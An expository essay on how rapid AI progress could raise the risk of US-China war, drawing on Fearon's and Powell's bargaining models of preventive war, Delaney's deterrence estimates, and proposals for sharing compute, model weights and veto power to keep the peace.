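# Reducing the risk of great-power war during rapid AI progress: power-sharing agreements and the steering of military technology

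## How a fast AI transition could lead to war

A great-power war is large-scale fighting between the most powerful states, and today it would most likely be a nuclear war. A fast AI transition is a period in which AI automates much of scientific and technical research, so that technology, including weapons, advances far faster than before. The worry is that governments now keep the peace under conditions they roughly understand, and a few years of very rapid invention could change those conditions before leaders work out how to respond. The United States and China lead in AI development and both have nuclear weapons, so most of the writing on this risk concerns them.

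Nuclear powers are usually thought to have avoided all-out war because any attacker expects to be destroyed in return, a situation known as mutually assured destruction. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, asks how rapid AI progress would affect that balance. He concedes that, before looking at the details, it might as easily cut the risk of war tenfold as raise it tenfold. But the yearly risk seems fairly low at present, so a tenfold cut would be welcome, while a tenfold rise could be catastrophic. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also see reasons for hope, since economic growth might ease scarcity and AI might help monitor arms-control agreements, but they still judge a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks) to be profoundly dangerous.

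Analysts disagree about how close such a transition is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took those figures as grounds to expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Ramez Naam, however, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real research work, AI systems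 manage far shorter tasks than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing.

### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys lives and wealth whoever wins, so two governments would both be better off if they could agree beforehand on the settlement that a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that an explanation of war between rational states must therefore show what kept the two sides from a deal that both would have preferred, not just that fighting looked attractive to a leader.

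In his example, two players must divide 100 dollars. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. If they go to war instead, each pays 20 dollars and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 30 dollars to each player on average (half of 100, less 20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30. More generally, let *p* be state A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B, as fractions of what is at stake. Both states prefer peace to war if A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Such shares exist even when one state is certain to win, because that state can demand a bigger share but still saves the cost of the war by taking it peacefully.

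The proof assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy all-or-nothing gambles, and that the two sides can divide the stakes as finely as they like. Fearon found three ways in which rational governments might still fail to reach the deal.

### What keeps states from the deal

He called one of them a commitment problem. A deal would suit both sides, but at least one of them would later have good reason to break it, and there is no world government to stop that. Fearon compares the situation to that of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a promise that the other should believe. People often behave better when they expect to meet again, but that doesn't help here, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed before there can be another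 meeting.

In the 100-dollar example, a large enough first-strike advantage can eliminate every workable deal. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins three times in four. Each player then expects 55 dollars from a surprise attack (75 less 20), and no split of the 100 dollars gives both players that much. Fearon thought such an extreme case unlikely in practice. He did not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the advantage of striking first. He expected first-strike advantages to narrow the range of workable deals instead, making every other obstacle to agreement more serious.

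AI could undermine promises between states by giving one of them a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Cotton-Barratt points out that promises hold today because a state that breaks its word can expect its rivals to punish it later. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to fear this. Suppose that one government is about to finish a superweapon and its rival offers to pay for a promise never to use it. The payment might suit both, but nothing would prevent the first government from taking the money and using the weapon anyway. The rival may therefore prefer a preventive war, started now to stop the other state from becoming stronger later. Even before it was built, a technology that threatened a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack could create the same temptation. Cotton-Barratt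 adds that if attack became much easier than defence, the leading state might also strike a weaker rival to keep it from developing anything destructive.

A state also cannot credibly promise to make no further demands when the concession it seeks would make it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. Fearon attributes the refusal largely to Finnish fear that Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Advanced chips and data centres could plausibly create the same problem in a bargain over AI, because a state that gave them up would bargain from a weaker position the next time.

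Governments may also fail to reach a deal because they have private information and a motive to bluff. If both players in the example feel sure of victory, each expects 80 dollars from war, and no division of 100 dollars can give both that much. They can't solve this just by telling each other how strong they are, because a state that wants a better bargain has reason to exaggerate its strength, so its rival discounts what it says. Fearon proved for one simple bargaining game, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, that costless announcements by the other side would change neither the demand nor the risk of war.

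The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is a historical example of this. Japanese commanders had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the Far East and knew how far their own army had improved. The Tsar and his advisers thought Japan would not dare attack and made no real concessions. Japan could not simply announce how good its forces were, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

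A secret AI breakthrough could convince one government that it would win a war while its rival, unaware of the breakthrough, is just as confident. Rendall and colleagues expect such disagreements because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles or aircraft, and because tests of its capabilities are imprecise. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an adversary had already penetrated its computer systems. METR's investigation at Anthropic gives some idea of how hard it is to assess AI capabilities. It lasted eleven weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and Anthropic cooperated, but the top of METR's estimated range was still more than double the bottom. An intelligence service trying to judge a hostile country's secret programme would have far less information.

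Fearon's remaining answer is that some stakes may be indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. With AI, one government might refuse to accept powerful systems in anyone's hands while another insisted on building them. Fearon found this explanation weaker than the other two. Governments can offer money or concessions on other matters, or in principle draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, in which a state struggles to trust its rival to honour a substitute arrangement.

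The explanations so far assume that states are rational and act as one person. Cotton-Barratt adds causes that appear without that assumption, and the plainest is error. Leaders under stress, with no comparable experience to learn from, may misread a position that changes every few months. For example, they might attack because they wrongly believe that a rival's new AI system is about to make it invincible. Fearon's own evidence gives some support to error as a cause. If secret knowledge of military strength often caused wars, we would expect leaders in a crisis to treat a rival's stubbornness as a sign that the rival was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He suggested that disagreements about strength may arise more from people's limited ability to reason about complicated military questions than from secrecy.

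Leaders may also gain from a war in which soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon considered this very important in practice but left it out of his analysis. AI could make it worse, because a dictator who can rule with AI systems instead of human supporters has less to fear from an unpopular war. Cotton-Barratt's last cause is national pride, which he thinks could contribute to a war but not cause one alone. For example, a public might be so attached to sovereignty that its government rejects an international body that could have kept the peace.

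### Fundamental instability and failure to navigate

Cotton-Barratt divides the danger into two kinds. Fundamental instability means that there is no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in maintaining. His examples are a world in which nuclear retaliation no longer works, and one in which a single state will soon outmatch all others and cannot credibly promise to leave them any power. Failure to navigate means that leaders do not reach a workable arrangement even though one exists. They may hold out for a better outcome that they mistakenly think is fair, or the only workable arrangement may be so complicated and unprecedented that they cannot identify it, or learn to trust it, in time.

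Fearon argues that because war is costly, a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting almost always exists in principle. There may still be no settlement that both sides would keep without an enforcer, which is why commitment problems are the main route to instability. Error and pride lead mostly to failures of navigation. Private information is harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt lists it among the rational causes of war, which he associates with instability, but when two governments miss an acceptable deal because they bluffed, that is also a failure to navigate to a settlement that was available.

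Better information can help leaders who are overlooking a good option, but it cannot help those who correctly see that they have none, and might even make them more determined to attack. Cotton-Barratt thinks failure to navigate is the easier of the two problems to reduce, and most of his direct proposals address it.

### What Cotton-Barratt proposes

His strategies address different causes of war. He says which causes the AI tools address, but for the first three strategies the reader has to infer the causes from the reasons he gives.

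| Strategy | What it would do | Cause of war it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Research for decision-makers | Give leaders an accurate view of the strategic position | Error |
| "We're all in this together" framing | Weaken the habit of seeing AI as a contest between nations | National pride |
| Agreements to share power from AI | Give every nuclear state a visible option better than war | Error; also commitment problems, if the shares last |
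| AI advice and automated negotiation | Help leaders to understand events and find acceptable terms | Error; indivisible stakes |
| AI-assisted arms inspection | Let a state prove key facts without exposing its other secrets | Private information |
| AI arbiters for treaties | Judge and enforce agreements where no higher authority exists | Commitment problems |
| AI tools for democratic accountability | Put leaders' decisions under closer scrutiny | Leaders who gain from war |

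Cotton-Barratt deliberately proposes sharing power rather than only benefits. Sharing benefits means giving others part of the wealth, services or access that AI produces, while sharing power means giving them lasting control, such as votes, vetoes, computing capacity or military parity. He doubts that benefits would be enough, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. Fearon's analysis provides a stronger reason. A rising state that hands over some of the sources of its new strength reduces its rival's motive to attack, whereas a state that only promises payments could stop paying once nobody could object.

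The AI tools in the table are an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Cotton-Barratt tentatively favours arms inspection, automated negotiation and accountability tools the most. He thinks AI arbiters are far from trustworthy enough to use, and he expects that, by default, the risk of war will rise before any of these tools is both effective and trusted. Developing them faster might shorten the dangerous period.

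Readers of the essay raised doubts about its less technical parts. One compared the first two strategies to public information campaigns in pandemics, which tend to change behaviour very little. Cotton-Barratt replied that pandemic campaigns have to influence whole populations, while preventing a nuclear war depends on a few decision-makers, who he thinks are more open to argument. That may be right, but neither had evidence about leaders in a nuclear crisis. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *AI takeoff and nuclear war* objected that AI able to help citizens oversee their leaders could also help leaders steer public opinion, and that leaders usually have more money and wider networks for doing so.

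Cotton-Barratt thinks a persistent slowdown in AI progress would help, but he finds it hard to name actions that would bring one about. He is warier of temporary pauses. A well-timed pause could give governments a chance to reach a common view of the strategic position, but bad timing could make the period after the pause more explosive, particularly if some states had kept developing AI in secret.

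## When fear of a rival's rise makes attack worthwhile

A state that expects a rival's AI to outmatch it has a reason to fight early, but an attack is worthwhile only if war would leave the state better off than the best peaceful offer it could trust its rival to honour. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when that happens. A simplified version of his reasoning helps to show what a government would have to believe about AI before an attack made sense.

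### An illustrative model

In a simple model, two states divide a stream of benefits, such as territory, trade and influence, worth 1 in total. One, the falling state, expects to become weaker relative to the other, the rising state. If the falling state attacks now, it wins everything with probability *p* and loses *c* from fighting, so attacking is worth *p* − *c*. If it waits, its chance of winning a later war drops to *p′*. The weight of the future, δ, is the share of the total value that comes after the shift in power, and the remaining 1 − δ comes before it.

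To buy peace, the rising state can hand over everything there is today, worth 1 − δ. Because of the commitment problem, the most it can credibly promise for later is what the falling state could get by fighting at that point, which is *p′* − *c*, or nothing at all if fighting would then cost more than it gained. The falling state therefore attacks if

*p* − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ · max(0, *p′* − *c*).

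Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war today, expects a 5% chance after its rival's breakthrough, and places 90% of the value in the future (*p* = 0.5, *p′* = 0.05, δ = 0.9). If war costs 0.3, attacking is worth 0.20 and waiting only 0.10, so the state attacks. If war costs 0.45, attacking is worth 0.05 and the state waits, even though it expects to lose nearly everything later. The decision changes at a cost of 0.40.

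So far, the state has been certain that the shift will come. If it is unsure, it has to average the value of waiting with and without the shift, weighted by how likely each is. At the lower cost of war, 0.3, waiting is worth 0.28 if the breakthrough never arrives, which is 0.10 today plus nine-tenths of the 0.20 that the state could still get by fighting. The state therefore attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than about 44% likely.

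The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the cost stays at 0.3 but the chance of winning falls from 50% to 5% in six equal steps instead of one, the declining state never attacks, because at each step the rising state can offer enough to make one more period of peace worthwhile. Powell's central point is that wars of this kind need a shift in power that is both large and rapid. His general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in one period is bigger than the bargaining surplus, meaning everything the two sides would save by not fighting.

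The illustrative model makes war look more attractive than Powell's does. In Powell's model, the falling state makes the offers and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If *d* is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys and Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning, a very patient falling state attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. For a shift of 45 percentage points, it attacks only if war would destroy less than about 31% of the stakes. In the earlier example, suppose war would also lower the rising state's payoff by 0.3. After the shift, the rising state would accept 0.65 rather than fight, leaving 0.35 for the falling state. Waiting would then be worth about 0.42 to the falling state, more than twice the value of attacking. A rising state could therefore remove much of the temptation to attack if it could credibly commit to leaving its rival part of the gains from peace, which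 is what most power-sharing proposals aim to make possible.

Powell also reports Fearon's result that concessions to a rival need not lead to war, even when they strengthen it. If each concession shifts the balance only slightly, the stronger side can keep asking for a little more and the weaker side will keep giving way. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, causes a jump in power. By analogy, a state that slowly lost its share of advanced chips might give way at every stage, but a single transfer that let its rival complete a decisive system would be much more dangerous.

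Powell's article also describes a motive for attack that does not depend on a sudden shift in power. Arming against a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer one attempt to eliminate the threat to paying for deterrence forever. An expensive AI arms race could create this motive even if neither side ever pulled ahead.

It is uncertain how often this explains real wars. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admitted that a shift in power larger than the whole bargaining surplus may seem implausible, partly because a state that expects to decline can offset some of the shift by spending more on arms. The strongest statistical support he found came from American state politics, where a party can lose control of a legislature by losing a few seats. He thought this evidence had limited relevance where institutions are weak, and he left the importance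 of shifting power as an open question. A fast AI transition might be one of the rare cases where the shift is large enough, since extra spending may do very little for a lagging state in the critical months.

### Uncertain power shifts

Powell's basic model treats the shift in power as something that simply happens, like uneven economic growth. But governments and companies choose to build data centres and train AI systems. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs on shifts that states cause by investing in military power. They argue that most large and rapid shifts are of this type, and that such shifts lead to war only when rivals are unsure whether the investment is taking place. If rivals could see the investment, the state would know that it would provoke an attack, and would not invest.

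Secrecy undermines this, because a state may gamble that it can finish before anyone notices, and a suspicious rival may attack on incomplete evidence. The suspicion may be wrong, as it was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons programmes that did not exist.

Governments can observe only part of a rival's progress in AI. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, notes that satellites can help estimate a data centre's capacity but can't show which algorithms it runs, and that outsiders will know even less if developers keep their best models for internal use. He expects greater uncertainty to make war more likely, but also warns that learning more about a rival's progress could alarm a previously calm government. In the illustrative model, better intelligence could lead a government to estimate the shift at 60% instead of 30%, and so to attack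 instead of waiting.

Debs and Monteiro's conclusion about perfect transparency also depends on the investing state backing down. This is doubtful for AI, which has so many civilian uses. A government might think that no rival would dare to bomb what looks like a commercial industry, and so keep investing openly.

### What war would cost

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends heavily on *c*. An all-out nuclear war would destroy most of what either government cares about, so a state that expected one would not attack at any of the probabilities used above. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a rival might still risk a limited attack, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, if it thought it could remove the American lead without setting off a full nuclear exchange. The paper adds that a non-nuclear option might make an attack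 more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response.

A rough calculation shows how confident the attacker would need to be. Suppose a limited war means a loss of 0.1 and a nuclear war a loss of 0.9. A one-in-four chance of escalation then gives an average loss of 0.3, as in the example where the state attacks. Once the chance of escalation passes three in eight, the average loss exceeds 0.40 and waiting is better. These numbers are invented, and a real leader might refuse to average over a nuclear war. But they show that the attacker must believe both that its rival's AI will very probably be decisive and that its rival will probably not escalate. The first belief makes the second less plausible, because a government that thought its AI project was about to decide the future would have a strong reason to defend it.

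Katzke and Futerman start from two claims that people make in favour of racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, they argue, a state cannot race without a serious risk of war unless its rivals don't grasp the stakes, cannot detect the project, or believe they can still win. They think a project of the required scale probably could not be kept secret. The other two exceptions may well describe the present, however. A Chinese government that doubted superintelligence or expected to catch up would have little reason to attack.

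### The historical record

Fear of a rival's growth is a familiar cause of war. The political scientist Jack Levy observes that historians find this preventive motive in many decisions to fight, and the historian A. J. P. Taylor even claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, for example, some German generals wanted to fight before Russia completed a rearmament programme due in 1917.

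Such claims are hard to test. As *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains, a statistical study needs to measure how leaders expected power to change, which is not the same as observed power. Leaders who felt the same fear but kept the peace are also easier to overlook than those who attacked. And the theory does not fit every important case. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will not start wars, since they can gain by waiting. They count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that started wars.

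Powell uses the same war to show that better information does not always help preserve peace. Britain and France made concessions through the 1930s while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident that no acceptable offer would satisfy him, which made war more likely.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer comparison with AI. Officials in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered using force to stop China from getting the bomb. In 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the costs and risks of an attack. That September, Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, judging, in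 the model's terms, that the shift in power was too small and the cost of attacking too high. China tested its first weapon a month later. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites, but no attack followed.

Other governments did strike. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. The record suggests that governments will use force to stop a dangerous technology only when the target cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, as both the United States and China can.

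Rendall and colleagues give the same reason for doubting that either would go to war over an activity that looks harmless, and add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. Their counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept what they describe as a possible decisive advantage for its rival. The crisis is a useful warning but an imperfect parallel, because Kennedy had photographs of missiles, while a government worried about AI would act on much less certain evidence. Kennedy also chose a naval blockade over the air strikes some of his advisers wanted.

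Past restraint may also be a poor guide to how states would act if AI could defeat nuclear retaliation. American officials could tolerate a Chinese bomb because their own arsenal would still protect them. A state that expected to lose that protection would have less reason to wait.

### Would China attack over American AI?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that threats of sabotage could deter states from racing to superintelligence. He breaks the case for expecting an attack into three premises and gives a probability for each. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader.

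| Premise | Delaney's probability | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% | Even superintelligence may struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
| China then attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | About 60% | China would fear escalation, or might expect to catch up |
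| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | American leaders may see retreat as weakness, or think China is bluffing |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that the threat or use of sabotage will slow AI by at least six months. It is not the chance of war. His figures imply a 42% chance that China carries out a damaging attack, but that includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and he thinks missile or nuclear strikes are far less likely. The outcome closest to war, in which China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, has a probability of about 17%. Even then, the United States might move its work to protected sites instead of retaliating.

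The multiplication also treats the premises as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected strong American retaliation. The result is therefore only a rough guide.

Delaney gives his highest probability to the premise about Chinese fears, but that probability looks too high. He argues that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and that good espionage should let China see this happening. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* he gave a state developing superintelligence alone a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. One reader of the post, who had spent time investigating the question, put the chance below 10% and thought that governments would probably share his scepticism. Another reader expected rivals to see even superintelligence mainly as a commercial product,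 with military uses that spread gradually, as those of computers did.

Beijing's beliefs matter here, and the evidence suggests that it is not yet thinking in these terms. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examined whether China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that reaches human level on a wide variety of tasks. It considered four interpretations of Chinese behaviour and concluded that the truth is a messy, still-developing mix of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and it might never do so. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

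CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost, and might not succeed. If Chinese officials agree, then in the illustrative model they expect their chance of winning to fall much less, and have no reason to attack.

Such indifference may not last. Delaney mentions that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China may recognise the danger late, with little time left to negotiate. Low concern today makes an early attack less likely, but it is a much weaker guide to what a surprised government would do later.

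The other weak point is the premise that China would attack, at least with anything more violent than cyber operations. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. Delaney replies that threats can deter without a clear red line, and that China could signal its limits by beginning with small attacks. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage, but it gives less reason to think China would start a war, because a campaign of small attacks gives both governments time to stop.

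### Why the leader might be the one to attack

Burdette and Demelash reach a similarly cautious conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper. They set out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war, apply them to AGI, and rate the risk as low in absolute terms. They also think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

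The state with the monopoly is the falling state in the model, even though it is the stronger of the two, because its advantage will shrink when its rival catches up. Suppose the monopoly gives it a 90% chance of winning today, at a cost of 0.1, and an even chance later. Attacking is then worth 0.80 and waiting 0.46. The monopolist would attack from its strongest position, unlike a laggard about to be overtaken, which has to gamble on a war it could easily lose.

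The example still assumes that war would do the attacker little harm, whereas fighting a rival with a working nuclear arsenal would do it great harm. A monopolist could also get much of what it wanted through threats. Even so, the possibility deserves more attention than it gets in arguments that China is the likely attacker. CNAS recommends that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might step in to block a Chinese AGI project. A rival that learned of such planning could take it as evidence that an American lead would be dangerous.

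### Taiwan and crisis pressure

The main danger may be that an AI race worsens an existing dispute, rather than that a government deliberately starts a war over AI. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already makes a war between the United States and China possible. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Such a war could start without either government deciding that attacking a data centre was worth the risk of nuclear war.

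Fighting over Taiwan would also make an attack over AI more worthwhile, because a state already at war counts only the extra cost of widening the war. Delaney thinks that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if hostilities had already broken out. In the illustrative model, the state that faced a total cost of 0.45 preferred to wait. If an existing war had already cost it more than 0.05, the remaining cost would be below the 0.40 threshold and it would attack.

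The first-strike advantages that Fearon described also matter in a crisis. Powell treats them as a rapid shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. By his figures, if war destroys 30% of the stakes, no settlement is stable once striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 43 percentage points. Like Fearon's extreme case, an advantage that large is unlikely in practice, but leaders could wrongly believe that one exists. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, particularly if AI has sped up military operations and left less time to think.

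The probability of this kind of war is harder to estimate than that of a planned attack, because it depends on events around Taiwan as well as on AI. But it requires fewer unusual beliefs. An ordinary territorial crisis would be enough if it began while both governments were unsure who was ahead and afraid of what they might lose by waiting. Beijing would not have to believe that superintelligence was close, or that China could destroy the American AI industry.

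## Sharing power: what can be divided and how much is enough

The falling state in the worked example attacks because it cannot count on receiving anything after its rival's breakthrough. Sharing would remove that motive by giving the state a secure stake in what follows, large enough to make peace worth at least as much to it as war. How large the stake must be depends on what it could get by fighting, and on whether it receives money, access or actual power.

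### The smallest share that prevents an attack

In the example, where war costs the falling state 0.3, an attack is worth 0.20 to it. A permanent share of 20%, starting now, is worth the same. The rising state could instead hand over everything in the first period, which is worth 0.10. The falling state would then need only another 0.10 from the future, which is worth 0.90 in total, so a share of about 11% from then on would be enough.

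These minimums rise quickly if the cost of war falls. At a cost of 0.1, an attack would be worth 0.40 and the permanent share would have to be 40%. The minimums also depend on what a state believes. A state that received everything in the first period, but thought the breakthrough only 60% likely, would need a later share of about 5% if the breakthrough came. If it was sure of the breakthrough but thought its rival only 50% likely to keep the bargain, it would need 22%.

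The rising state could give away much more than the minimum and still prefer peace. If it too would lose 0.3 from war, fighting is worth only 0.20 to it, and it would rather give away up to 80% than fight. Many divisions would therefore keep the peace, but the two governments still have to choose one, and Cotton-Barratt fears that each might hold out for the division it considers fair. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states that care about the future have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will live with the terms for longer. The incentive to hold out would be especially strong if the division of power from AI were permanent.

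### What a state could share

A government could offer several kinds of share, though the calculation treats them as one. In the table, compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI, and model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the system.

| What the stronger state shares | What the weaker state gets | How the stronger state could take it back |
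|---|---|---|
| Income | Payments from the profits of AI | Stop paying |
| Access to AI services | Use of systems that run in the stronger state's data centres | Cut off access |
| Compute | Chips and data centres on its own territory | Use force, or withhold replacements until the chips are obsolete |
| Model weights | A copy of an AI system to run itself | It cannot recall the copy, but can build something better |
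| Votes or vetoes over AI projects | A say in what developers train and use | Ignore the vote, if it can continue alone |
| Military parity | The ability to fight or retaliate | Win a new arms race |

Income and access to services are benefits rather than power, because the recipient depends on the giver's continued goodwill. Parity is clearly power, and so is compute that the recipient physically controls. A vote gives much less power if the stronger state can carry on without the voters, for example because all the data centres are in its own territory.

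Benefits and power also overlap. As Chadefaux (2011) points out in *Bargaining over power*, a state can spend money on military strength as well as on comfort. A government with a large income from AI could buy its own data centres if someone would sell it the chips.

Cotton-Barratt's claim that many people value power for its own sake is a judgement rather than a finding. In the worked example, a government that values income without control half as much as the same income with control would ask for 22% of later income instead of 11%, after receiving everything in the first period. If it values income without control less than about a ninth as much, a deal based only on benefits becomes impossible, because even all of the later income would be too little. In less extreme cases, the preference increases the share of income needed to keep the peace. It also makes sharing power harder, since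 a rising state that values control for its own sake will be reluctant to give any away.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of preference matters. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed an agreement limiting Japan's navy. Payments might not have satisfied the army and the many right-wing politicians who, according to Chadefaux, saw his signature as a betrayal of the country's growing influence.

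The worked example also quantifies the stronger argument for sharing power, which is that a state can stop sharing the benefits once nobody can object. Suppose that nobody enforces the deal, and that after the shift the weaker state can secure only what it could gain by fighting. If fighting would lose it the equivalent of 30% of the benefits, it would need about a 41% chance of winning to secure 11%. Its chance could therefore fall from 50% only to 41%, instead of to 5%, so even a modest share of the benefits would require near military parity.

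Parity may be unnecessary if the weaker state can still do its rival serious harm. Suppose war would do the stronger state harm equal to 6% of what is at stake. If the weaker state could make a final offer that its rival had to accept or go to war over, a 5% chance of winning would secure it 11% of what is at stake. But if the stronger state could set the terms, the weaker state would get nothing. This suggests that two less demanding forms of power might provide much of the benefit of parity. Nuclear weapons that survive a first strike keep war damaging for the stronger state, and a veto over joint projects gives the weaker state some influence over the terms.

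### Bargaining over the sources of power

When states share compute or weapons, every change in the shares also changes who would win the next dispute over them. Sharing income largely avoids this problem. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models the problem with two states whose territory in one period determines their chances of winning a war in the next. In each period, state A announces a new division, and state B accepts it or fights. B keeps giving way to small demands as long as neither state is risk-seeking, the states can divide the territory as finely as they like, and a small transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly.

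An agreement that divides the sources of power can keep the peace and still slowly destroy one of its members. With the numbers from the worked example, suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory and they start with half each. A can then take 3% of the total every period, until B disappears after 17 periods. If the territory had no effect on military strength, A would take 30% at once but could never take more. B would keep 20% permanently, which is what fighting is worth to it.

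Whether this happens depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Fearon measures it by how much a small gain in resources improves a state's odds in war. If the improvement is large (offence dominance), the state that starts with fewer resources usually loses nearly everything over time. If it is small (defence dominance), a state that makes concessions loses strength more slowly than it loses resources, so it becomes more determined to resist. For example, suppose that fighting would do B damage worth 10% of the total resources, and that holding an extra 10% of the total raises A's chance of winning by only 5 percentage points. The division then settles at 70% for A and 30% for B from almost any starting point.

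By analogy, an even division of compute would be fragile if a slightly larger share brought an overwhelming military advantage. Fearon conjectured that even under offence dominance, a division would last if neither side preferred war to keeping it and neither could change it without the other's consent. If he is right, an agreement on shares of compute should let each side veto changes to those shares.

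Fearon found that a jump in power need not be large to make war possible. If states can transfer resources only in fixed units, and they care enough about the future, one of them may fight rather than give up a single unit. This happens only when power is moderately unequal. When it is roughly equal, neither state wants to fight to change the division, and when it is extremely unequal, the weaker state has too little chance of winning. Chadefaux gives a country's first nuclear weapon as an example of a jump. A copy of the weights of a decisive AI system could have the same effect. Compute looks safer to bargain over because governments can divide it into thousands of small portions.

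#### Giving up future strength

Chadefaux objects to the usual theory of preventive war on the grounds that a state whose sudden rise might frighten a rival into attacking could give up some of its future strength. In his two-period model, states bargain separately over benefits and over capabilities, such as weapons, which matter only because they affect who would win a war. He proved that war never occurs if the states can trade capabilities freely, however large or sudden the expected shift in power. In the worked example, the rising state could limit its own build-up, or strengthen its rival, until the rival's later chance of winning was 41% instead of 5%. The rising state would not have to promise to be generous later, because its rival would be strong enough to insist on it.

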